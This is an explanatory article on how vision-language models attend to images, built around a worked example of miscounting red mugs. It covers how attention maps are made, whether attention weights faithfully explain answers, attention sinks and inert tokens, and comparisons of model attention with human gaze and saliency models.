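# When vision-language models attend to the wrong objects: visual reference, distractors and counting errors

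## How a vision-language model attends to an image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question, it writes an answer. People use these models to describe scenes, read charts and count objects. Counting is convenient for studying their mistakes because anyone can check the answer against the picture.

Some wrong answers suggest that the model used something in the image that was irrelevant to the question. To check, researchers often examine the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on other parts of the input when processing one part. They can display attention as a heat map over the image, and these maps often have bright patches on objects the question wasn't about. Whether those patches explain a wrong answer depends on how the model works and how the researcher made the map.

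In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows three red mugs, two blue mugs and one red plate on a table beside a bright window. A model is asked "How many red mugs are there?" and answers 4 instead of 3. It may have counted a blue mug, the plate, or one of the red mugs twice, and each of these errors would produce the same answer.

### From picture to answer

*Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) describes the usual vision-language model as having three modules: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In the Qwen3-VL model family (Qwen, 2025), the projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors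 into one.

Each vector the projector outputs is a visual token. A token is the unit a language model processes, and in text it is a word or a piece of a word. Visual tokens go into the input in the same way as word vectors, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the older Qwen2.5-VL.

There are usually far more visual tokens than text tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2,305 visual tokens across 30 prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 65 tokens for the system message and question together. No visual token carries a label such as "mug". A mug spans several tokens, and a token at its edge also covers some of the table. The encoder also lets all patches exchange information, so the vector for the mug's rim already reflects some of its surroundings.

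Some newer models add visual information at more than one point. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens inside the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared nine released models and found that the original DeepStack adds extra tokens from higher-resolution crops, while the Qwen and Granite versions reuse the same image grid. In all of these models, a visual token holds more visual information at the fourth layer than when it entered the first.

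According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), the input typically starts with a system message, followed by the visual tokens and then the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and what it has written so far, then selects one token and adds it to the sequence. If the model always selects the most probable token, an answer of 4 means that "4" had a higher probability than "3" at that step.

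In this sequence, visual tokens stand for image content, and so do words in the question or response that name something visible, such as "mugs" in the question, or "window" if the model writes that the mugs are near the window. "Image-referential token" is a descriptive name for both kinds, not an established technical term. Image-referential tokens can be irrelevant to the question, as the visual tokens that cover the window are when the question is about the number of red mugs.

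### The attention formula

The language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector of every token. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture. For each token the model computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by matrices that it learned in training:

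- a query, which the model uses when it updates that token
- a key, which the model compares with the queries of other tokens
- a value, which holds the information that the token can pass on.

To update token *i*, the model compares its query with the key of each token *j* in its context. It turns the results into attention weights, and then adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}\qquad\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

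The dot product of *q* and *k* is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dot products also tend to grow with *d_k*, the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large values would slow down training, so they divided by the square root of *d_k*. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials makes each token's weights add up to 1.

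Suppose that only four visual tokens are in view, with invented scaled scores of 2 for a red mug, 1 for a blue mug, 1 for the red plate and 0 for the window. The attention weights are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The blue mug and the plate each get a fifth of the attention because each matches half of the description "red mug". Even the window gets some, because an exponential is never zero, so a little attention on an irrelevant object is normal. Each weight also depends on the other tokens in view. Without the plate, the red mug's weight would rise from 0.53 to 0.67, although the mug itself would be unchanged.

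A token's contribution to the output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still add little if its value vector is small. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A layer performs this calculation several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own matrices and so its own attention weights. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, mixes them and adds the result to the token's existing vector. The first transformer had six layers with eight heads in each. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model used in many studies, has 32 layers of 32 heads, according to *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026). It therefore computes 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token.

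Because each layer builds on the one before, information from different tokens becomes mixed. In the middle layers, the vector at the position of a blue mug also holds information from earlier tokens, so attention to that position does not prove that the model is using the mug's appearance.

### Making an attention map

An attention map is a picture of the weights on the visual tokens. To make one, a researcher selects a generated token, takes its weights on all the visual tokens, combines them over some set of layers and heads, and lays the results over the photograph. With a plain average over all *L* layers and *H* heads, the brightness at visual token *j* is

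$$m_t(j)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A[l,h,t,j]$$

where *A* holds the attention weights and *t* marks the generated token. Gupta and colleagues use this average and then add it up over the whole image, which gives a single number for how much attention the image receives at each step. Each choice in the recipe can change the resulting picture.

The attention weights that produce a word belong to the position whose input is the previous word. If the model writes "There are 4 red mugs", the attention map for "4" comes from the position where "are" is the input. The position where "4" is the input produces "red". If the model answers with only a digit, the map comes from the last token of the prompt. An error of one step is easy to miss because the two maps can look alike. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B named a strawberry, Gupta and colleagues found high attention to the image at the step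 that produced the word and again at the next step, when the word became the input.

Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *DyCo-RL*, use attention from only the last layer, whereas Gupta and colleagues average over all layers. The choice matters because attention varies with depth. *VisiPruner* (2025) displayed attention at several depths and found that it moved towards the regions the instruction concerned only in the middle layers. In shallow and deep layers, it fell on the same regions whatever the instruction was. *CLAIM* (2025) found the strongest attention to the image in the first two layers, in heads that contributed little to understanding.

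Gupta and colleagues also split their results by depth. The profile was flat in early layers and had the sharpest peaks in late ones, but attention to the image rose at the same times at every depth, so averaging across layers did not hide a conflict. This is consistent with the finding in *VisiPruner*, because Gupta and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the image as a whole, while *VisiPruner* examined where in the image it goes. Location is what matters in the mugs example, and a map from the last layer could show the same bright spot on the window for every question.

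*Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) reports that in several model families only a small subset of heads consistently concentrates on relevant regions. Its evidence is a set of example maps, but *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* describes a similar sparsity in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If ten heads out of 1,024 pick out the red mugs, a plain average gives those ten less than one per cent of the weight. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) therefore selects individual heads that give a large share of their attention to the image and concentrate it in few places. Selection can bias the evidence, however, because heads chosen for highlighting the right objects will produce maps that do the same.

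In some models the first input token, a formatting marker, receives about 0.3 of all attention. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets the attention to this token to zero before averaging the layers. Gupta and colleagues keep the token and subtract each part's average attention over the dataset, which leaves only the deviations from that average. Display software usually also rescales the map so that its brightest point stands out. A bright spot may therefore represent very little attention, because the image as a whole may receive only a small share. On one set of 150 questions that came after the image, Abhinandan and colleagues found that the image's share was 0.094 in the layer where it was highest.

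Attention maps are incomplete for some recent models. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5-4B has ordinary attention in only eight layers, with 128 heads in total. Its other layers compress the context into a state of fixed size. *TokenGate* (2026) notes that such layers in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B have no attention weights. Any image information that passes through them therefore does not appear on an attention map.

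### Whether the question comes before or after the image

The sums in the attention formula run only over tokens up to position *i*, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. This restriction is called the causal mask. The model enforces it by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

When the image comes first, the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. The tokens for the blue mugs have the same vectors whether the user then asks about red mugs, blue mugs or the window. The model can only select the red mugs later, at the question and answer tokens.

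Placing the prompt before the image removes this limit. Abhinandan and colleagues used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B with those the model computes for the image alone. The similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and the system message in front caused the small difference. When the question came before the image, the similarity fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put counting questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" before the image and found that the visual tokens then carried information about which objects matched.

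The order of the image and text depends on the model and the prompt. Song and colleagues point out that several models require the image first. In Gupta and colleagues' study, LLaVA-OneVision received the image before the text and Qwen2.5-VL received it after, so maps from the two models reflect different flows of information.

Abhinandan and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested answered less accurately when the question came before the image than when it came after. On NaturalBench, a test set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1 per cent of question groups entirely right with the question last and 27.0 per cent with the question first. The order made no significant difference for the fifth model, Gemma-3-27B. It was also the largest model and the only one whose language model lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, so the cause of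 the exception is unclear.

The paper's explanation is that when the question comes first, hundreds of visual tokens separate it from the answer, so the model draws on it less when answering. Stating the question both before and after the image brought the score back to 35.0 per cent, while adding extra copies of the image after a single question barely helped.

They also tested which parts of the input the answer position uses, by setting its attention to one part to zero in every layer. When the question came last, cutting attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while cutting attention to the image had no effect. The image must have influenced the answer indirectly, most likely through the question tokens, which had already drawn on it. The test covered only one model and 250 pairs of yes/no questions, on which accuracy was just 59 per cent before any attention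 was cut. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious when reading attention maps in the mug example. A map for the token "4" might have no bright spot on the plate even if the plate caused the error, because the model could have attended to the plate a few tokens earlier, at the word "red".

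## Visual reference, salience and evidence for an answer

Suppose an attention map for the wrong answer 4 has a bright patch on the red plate. The patch alone doesn't show that the model counted the plate as a mug. We also need to know what the visual token stands for, how strongly the region draws attention in general, and whether the region's content changed the answer.

### Definitions

Visual reference is the relation between a token and the thing in the image that it stands for, whether or not that thing matters to the question. For example, the visual tokens that cover a window stand for that window whatever the question is.

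Salience is a region's tendency to draw attention whatever the question is. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) measures enrichment, a region's share of the attention on the image divided by its share of the image's patches. If the window covers a tenth of the photograph and receives three tenths of the attention, its enrichment is 3. To show that the window is salient, its enrichment would have to stay high when the questions were about the mugs or the table, because a single high value might come from a question about the window. The paper also reports that attention in vision-language models is concentrated along the border of the image, so an object near the edge could look important whatever it was.

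Researchers who study human vision distinguish between looking freely at a scene and searching it for a named object. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to predict where people look under each condition. When the condition changed, the predictions generally shifted between regions in the same direction as human gaze. Maps built from the attention weights of Qwen and Gemma models matched the human data less closely, but they also changed with the goal. An attention map can therefore reflect both what is salient in the image and the question the model was given.

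Question-conditioned evidence is image content that affects the answer because of what this question asks. To measure the effect, a researcher can alter a region *r* and compute how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

$$E_r(a\mid q)=\log p(a\mid x,q)-\log p(a\mid x_r,q)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x_r* is the image with the region altered, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer the model gave. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add, so the formula also works for answers longer than one token. A negative result means the alteration made the answer more probable.

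Besides being positive, the drop must depend on the question, because some alterations lower the probability of any answer. The invented numbers below show the effect of painting over parts of the mug photograph when the model answers "4" to "How many red mugs are there?" and "wood" to "What is the table made of?".

| Region painted over | Probability of "4" | Drop | Probability of "wood" | Drop |
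|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | | 0.90 | |
| One red mug | 0.10 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Red plate | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| One blue mug | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Window | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Painting over the plate makes "4" a quarter as probable and hardly affects "wood", the answer to the comparison question, so the plate was evidence for the count. Painting over the window lowers the probability of both answers by the same proportion, perhaps because the grey rectangle makes the whole picture harder to interpret, so the window was not evidence about mugs in particular. A real study would need more than one comparison question, and the choice of questions affects the result.

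### What justifies an answer and what the model used

In this example, the plate is evidence for "4" in the sense that the model used it, but it does not justify the answer, because a plate is not a mug. People often use "evidence" to mean both what a model used and what justifies its answer, and these differ whenever the model relies on the wrong thing.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, combined the two in one test. They started from human annotations of the objects that a person would need to answer each question. They then ran the model with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes on a question if

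$$\hat a_{\text{all}}=\hat a_{\text{rel}}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_{\text{all}}\neq\hat a_{\text{irrel}}$$

where each *â* is the model's answer in one of the runs. Suppose that the model answers 4 when it sees everything. If it answers 3 from the red mugs alone, it fails, because something irrelevant had changed the count. If it had counted one red mug twice, it would probably answer 4 from the red mugs alone and something else from the remaining objects. It would then pass with a wrong answer. Reich and colleagues accept this outcome, since a model can rely on the right objects and still make a mistake with them.

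Requiring both conditions guards against crediting a model that ignores the image. Earlier work scored the conditions separately, using the probability of the model's original answer. Sufficiency is the fall in that probability when only the relevant objects remain, and it should be small. Comprehensiveness is the fall when only the irrelevant objects remain, and it should be large. A model that guesses from the wording of the question has perfect sufficiency, because removing objects from the image doesn't change its answer. Reich and colleagues found many questions with good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness.

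Their experiments used models that receive an image as a list of detected objects, so they could remove a mug by leaving it off the list. Removing it from a photograph would require filling in the space where it was.

More recent work also suggests that the image regions a model uses can differ from the regions that justify its answer. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) uses causal tracing, a family of methods that corrupt parts of a computation to find which ones the output depends on. It reports that visual tokens with a large causal effect often lay outside the target region. But these tokens may still carry information about the target, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches.

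### Plausible and faithful explanations

An attention map is an explanation when someone offers it as the reason for an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

The bright plate is a highly plausible explanation of the wrong count because it is red and adding it to the three mugs gives four. But these facts don't show how the model reached its count. If the model counted one mug twice, the explanation is unfaithful, even though the map looks just as convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

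Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness. To recognise a faithful explanation, people would already have to understand how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Labels for the correct answer or the correct region do not help either, because they record what the model should have done rather than what it did.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

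By these standards, the annotations that Reich and colleagues used are a test of the model but would be a poor test of a map. If a model counted the plate, a faithful map should highlight the plate, even though the annotators marked it as irrelevant.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails. It would be more useful to show which models, tasks or inputs a method is reliable enough for. No agreed measure has emerged since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies whose results vary between tasks and models.

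### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights are faithful began with text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads text in both directions) with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

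For the first expectation, they compared attention with the model's sensitivity to each word and with the effect of deleting it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention's agreement was about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.30 with deletion. Agreement with sensitivity rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes words together before it applies attention, so the weight at one position no longer corresponds to a single word.

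Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the substitute on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. They argued that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading if attention to "was" gives the same output. But changing the weights did change the prediction when a few words were decisive, as in hospital notes that mentioned diabetes.

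Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but rejected the argument from substitute weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learns together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention could be an explanation even if a second one existed.

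They supported the reply with experiments:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention had almost no work to do there, so the dataset could not settle whether attention explains anything.
- They trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any interference. In some cases it already varied a great deal.
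- They trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. This succeeded, though the attention differed less than when Jain and Wallace altered each text separately.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the trained substitute.

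The last experiment is good evidence that the original weights contained information about which words mattered, although the substitute weights worked just as well on one of the four datasets. It doesn't show that the original model used those words in the way the weights suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that, given their substitute models, researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation.

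Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a refutation. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the original paper assumes that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. The reply relies more on comparing whole models that make the same predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know how much each input token contributed should use methods designed to compute that.

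Neither side tested anything like a current vision-language model. Such a model mixes information far more than a network with one attention layer does, so the concern about mixing is stronger for it, but the specific numbers do not apply.

### From a bright patch to a cause

A person who blames the plate because it is bright on the map relies on three premises:

1. The high weight means that the model took information from the plate.
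2. That information affected the answer.
3. It did so because of what the question asked.

Each can be false while the ones before it are true.

A high weight may move little information if the value vector is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. If the plate had a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution would have length 0.03. A red mug with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 1 would contribute 0.10, over three times as much. The start marker is an extreme case, since Gupta and colleagues consider it a placeholder unlikely to hold anything useful.

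The same thing can happen inside the image. *AnswerMap* (2026) asked models to point to a described object and checked whether the attention map was bright at that point. For Qwen3-VL-4B, even in the layer where attention performed best, the map ranked the correct cell above a random one only 38 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which stayed in place when the description changed. The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was 63 per cent, so the result depends on the model.

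Even if the model took in information about the plate, it may not have used it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave to questions about whether an object was present. In about 15 per cent of them, attention was concentrated on the correct object, so the model could attend to a chair and still answer "No" to "Is there a chair?". *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports more generally that models found the right region and failed to use it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention fell on the correct region but the text gave it the wrong attribute. A model could likewise recognise the plate as a plate, leave it out of the count, and still reach 4 by counting a red mug twice.

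In some systems, attention tracks the image regions that the model uses. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) found heads that direct attention to the described object, and disabling them made the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions that a specially trained component attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while hiding random regions lowered it to 77.7 per cent. *AnswerMap* found a much weaker effect for ordinary attention in Qwen3-VL-4B. Hiding the most-attended regions changed 19 per cent of correct answers to questions about text in images, compared with 8 per cent for random regions. Attention is therefore a more reliable guide to the regions used in some models and heads than in others, which is consistent with a graded view of faithfulness.

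Finally, a region can affect the answer regardless of which objects the question asks about. If a sticker on the window shows a large "4", a model that copies the number might answer 4 whether the question is about red mugs, blue mugs or plates. The sticker would then influence the answer, but it is not evidence about red mugs, however bright it is on the map. Testing with questions that do not ask for a number could miss this problem, because the sticker might not affect those answers.

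### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when the model mistakes a plate for a mug, but harder when an object contributes to a correct answer without being part of that answer.

To answer 3 correctly, the model has to establish that the blue mugs are not red, and it may need to attend to them to do so. Painting over one of them would leave the correct count at 3, so the drop in the probability of "3" would be close to zero. Recolouring it red would make the correct count 4, and the probability of "3" should fall sharply. Given the question, the mug's colour therefore affects the answer, although its presence does not. The formula measures the effect of one particular alteration, so a drop near zero does not show that a region has no influence. The blue mug is still a distractor because it does not match the description and, while it stays blue, should not change the count.

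If a plate stands to the left of a bottle and a model is asked "What is left of the bottle?", in the sense of position, the plate is the referent and the answer. The model must still locate the bottle to answer correctly, and moving the bottle to the other side of the plate would change the correct answer. The bottle is therefore evidence, not a distractor, and a researcher who marked only the plate as relevant would wrongly record attention to the bottle as a mistake.

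Some questions have no referent in the image. The answer to "How many green mugs are there?" is 0 for the mug photograph, so the model can only attend to things other than green mugs. Blue mugs are sensible places to look, since they are the right kind of object. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* found that attention also changed with the goal in images that did not contain the target. Painting over any one object leaves the answer at 0, but painting a blue mug green makes it 1. The evidence for the answer is the absence of green mugs across the whole scene, which no small region can show. The test by Reich and colleagues has a similar difficulty here, because there is no obvious set of relevant objects to keep.

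Redundancy causes the opposite problem, in which strong evidence looks like none. Suppose an image shows three red mugs, the question is "Is there a red mug?", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. Any one of the mugs is enough to justify the answer. Covering any one of them might lower the probability only to 0.97, but covering all three might lower it to 0.05. That drop of 0.93 is much larger than the sum of the three separate drops, which is about 0.03. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false in this case.

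*AnswerMap* avoids the problem by testing whether a region is sufficient for the answer instead of whether it is necessary. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows each strip to the model alone, and asks whether the described object is there. The score for a location is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. Each red mug can then score highly whatever else is in the picture. But if two mugs are in different rows and columns, the multiplication also gives high scores to the two empty places where one mug's row crosses the other's column, and these would look like extra mugs in a counting question.

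These cases are one reason why how an attention map looks is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained a classifier to predict correctness from 11 features of attention in three vision-language models. The classifier was right 52 to 55 per cent of the time, close to chance, although a more elaborate one did somewhat better in a separate test. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* found scattered attention in about 22 per cent of correct answers. Most of these answers were to questions such as "Is this a rainy day?", which do not depend on any one object.

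Some evidence does link where a model attends to whether it answers correctly. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found that an average of 13.1 per cent of the attention between visual tokens involved regions relevant to the question when the answer was correct, compared with 4.2 per cent when it was incorrect. Where attention falls may therefore be more informative than how concentrated it is. However, the difference does not show that misplaced attention caused the errors, because small objects take up fewer tokens and are also harder to recognise.

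Attending to a distractor is not in itself an error. A model may attend to a blue mug to check its colour and still correctly answer 3. If it answers 4, it may have attended to the mug in the same way and made its mistake elsewhere.

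## Why irrelevant objects draw attention

An irrelevant part of an image can be bright on an attention map for several reasons. An image token may draw attention regardless of its content, a region may stand out visually, the form of the question may shift attention away from the target, or an object may match part of the description. More than one of these causes can affect the same patch. Comparing maps for different questions about the same photograph helps separate the causes, because changing the question affects each one differently.

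### Attention sinks in the image

Attention weights add up to 1, so a head must distribute attention even when no earlier token is relevant. In text-only language models, much of this attention goes to tokens with little meaning, such as the start marker, commas and line breaks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some visual tokens also absorb attention in this way. When LLaVA-1.5-7B processed the words "knife" and "cup" for one photograph, the same irrelevant patches received high attention both times.

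To identify these tokens, they looked at the vectors inside the language model. A few entries in the start marker's vector are far larger than the rest, and their positions depend only on the underlying language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are entries 1415 and 2533. The irrelevant patches had spikes in the same two entries, and the relevant patches did not. Kang and colleagues measured the spike as

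$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k^2}}$$

where *x* is the token's vector, *n* is the number of entries in it and *D* is the set of special entries. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, so the result is the number of times larger the spike is. In one example it was above 50 for both the start marker and an irrelevant patch, and 5.8 for a relevant patch. They classified a visual token as a sink if the value was at least 20.

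The spikes appear in the second layer and last until the final one. LLaVA-1.5 receives the image before the question, so the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the spikes. This helps explain why the bright patches stay in place when the question changes.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. The model's performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other visual tokens. Both results suggest that the model takes little information from sinks despite their large attention weights.

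Sinks are usually in the background, but so are most visual tokens. On the Pascal VOC image set, 90.5 per cent of sinks fell outside the main object, compared with 82.9 per cent of all visual tokens. On COCO, a larger set of everyday photographs, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. A bright patch on a blank wall could therefore be a sink, but its location is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the patch stays bright for unrelated words.

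Kang and colleagues treated the attention on sinks as spare capacity and moved some of it to the rest of the image. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, works as follows for each text token:

1. Ignore every head that gives the image less than 0.2 of its attention.
2. Among the others, keep the heads in which non-sink tokens receive a large enough share of the attention on the image. The threshold was between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the type of task.
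3. In those heads, take 60 per cent of the weight from every sink, whether text or visual, and divide it among the non-sink visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the start marker, 0.05 to a sink on the wall, 0.20 to the red mugs, 0.10 to the other objects and 0.15 to ordinary text. The sinks hold 0.55, so the method takes 0.33 from them. Attention to the red mugs rises from 0.20 to 0.42, and attention to the other objects from 0.10 to 0.21. Both grow by the same factor, so if the plate received half as much attention as a red mug before, it still does. This happens because the method separates sinks from the rest of the image, but not referents from distractors.

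The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 62.0 to 63.5, and the newer Qwen2-VL-7B's from 64.5 to 64.7. It had to be limited to selected attention heads, because redistributing attention in all of them left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce answers. The improvement probably came from the extra attention to the rest of the image, since blocking the sinks had made little difference. The gains therefore do not show that the sinks had caused the errors.

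### Inert and dead tokens

Some tokens behave like sinks without having large spikes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tokens in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* using the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer. In one photograph, the lens decoded a visual token on a phone as meaningless words at first and as "phone" after layer 20. It decoded some background tokens as the meaningless string "kwiet" at one layer after another. Chen and colleagues call such tokens inert.

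They collected the recurring meaningless words from 500 images and classified a visual token as inert if those words appeared at enough of its layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only about 1 per cent of visual tokens were inert, but three quarters of these were among the 5 per cent of visual tokens that received the most attention. About 43 per cent of the inert tokens did not meet the spike criterion. In the phone example, two of the five patches that stayed bright had no unusual values in entries 1415 and 2533.

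Chen and colleagues also tested which criterion better identified the tokens that stayed among the ten most attended during the first five steps of a caption. Their criterion did better, but the comparison partly favours it because they had chosen its recurring words using a score that included attention during the first ten steps. The logit-lens result still shows that a visual token can attract attention without a spike in the expected place.

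Masking the inert tokens barely affected LLaVA's answers to yes/no questions about which objects were present. Penalising attention to them slightly raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 18.2 per cent to between 19.0 and 20.2 per cent, depending on the strength of the penalty. That is four to ten more captions out of 500, and stronger penalties did not consistently cause larger rises. This is weak evidence that inert tokens do something useful.

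Inert tokens received a larger share of the attention on the image when the model named an absent object than when it named one that was present. Chen and colleagues conclude that inert tokens distract the model and so contribute to the mistake. The same correlation could also arise if the mistake came first. If the model is about to write "ball" because balls often appear in tennis scenes, but the image contains no ball, its attention heads may find no matching region and leave their attention on the inert tokens.

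Other visual tokens carry little information about the image but also receive little attention. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) sorted the visual tokens entering the language model into groups of similar vectors. About 60 per cent were "alive", meaning they carried content specific to the image. The others were nearly the same in every photograph. Some of these were sinks, and the rest, about 30 per cent of all visual tokens, were "dead" tokens that had no clear meaning and together received less than 8 per cent of the attention.

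Removing the dead tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised its average score over several benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Dead tokens therefore do not explain bright patches, but they can explain dark ones. A patch may be dark because its vector holds nothing distinctive, even if the object at that position matters to the question.

Fan, Tong and colleagues removed the visual sinks as well, and the average score stayed almost the same, at 52.8. The attention those sinks had received went to sinks in the system message. Deleting a bright sink from the mug photograph would therefore not necessarily shift attention to the red mugs.

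### Salient regions

Unlike a sink, a salient region can contain useful information. The bright window in the mug photograph has strong edges and high contrast, which might attract attention whatever the question. Researchers have long built models that predict where people look from such properties alone. The Itti–Koch model marks places that differ from their surroundings in brightness, colour or orientation. Graph-based visual saliency (GBVS) marks places distinct from the rest of the image, and the spectral residual method marks departures from the usual statistics of natural images. None of these models takes a question as input, so each produces the same map of an image for every task.

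In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared these maps with human gaze and with the attention of several models. They recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Of these participants, 22 described the scene (the describing task), and 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to (the social task).

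Their main experiment tested four small captioning models that they trained themselves. They added two large pretrained models as baselines, Qwen3.5 9B and Molmo 7B-D, which has open weights and training data. For each large model and task, they used the single attention head whose map best matched human gaze, out of 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. They chose the head on some photographs and scored it on others to guard against chance matches.

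The scores below are percentages of the agreement between one participant and another, so a map that scored 100 would predict a person's gaze as well as another person's gaze does. The last two columns remove the part of the match explained by people's tendency to look at the centre of a photograph.

| Map | Social | Describing | Social, centre removed | Describing, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
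| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| GBVS | 76 | 92 | 20 | 21 |
| Spectral residual | 68 | 77 | 60 | 72 |
| Edge strength | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |
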